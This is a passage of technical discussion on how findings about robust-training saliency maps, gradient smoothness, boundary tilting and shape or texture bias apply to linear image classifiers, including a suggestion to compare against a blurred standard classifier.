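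The ratings that Bhusal and colleagues collected are harder to apply to linear classifiers. The students who gave the ratings saw a different map for each image, fitted to the object in it, whereas a linear classifier has a single picture of its weights for all images. If people dislike maps with missing parts, they may prefer the smoother pictures from ℓ2 training to the mostly blank ones from strong ℓ∞ training, but this is a guess.

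Applying a symmetric blur to an image before a linear classifier sees it gives the same score as blurring the classifier's weights instead. A designer can therefore get a smoother weight picture without adversarial training, provided a penalty stops the training from using very large weights to cancel the blur. Since blurring accounted for much of what the students liked, a test of robust weight pictures should also include a blurred standard classifier.

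Helland and VanHoudnos attribute recognisable gradients in deep networks to two combined effects of adversarial training, a better-oriented boundary and a smoother score. A linear classifier's score is already a straight-line function of the input, so smoothing can only change how steeply it rises, which doesn't change the picture the gradient forms. Any improvement must therefore come from the boundary's orientation, which the tilting angle measures.

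The benchmark results on shape and texture hardly apply to linear classifiers. A linear classifier of pixels can't respond consistently to a texture or shape whose position in the image varies, so it has no bias toward either for robust training to change.
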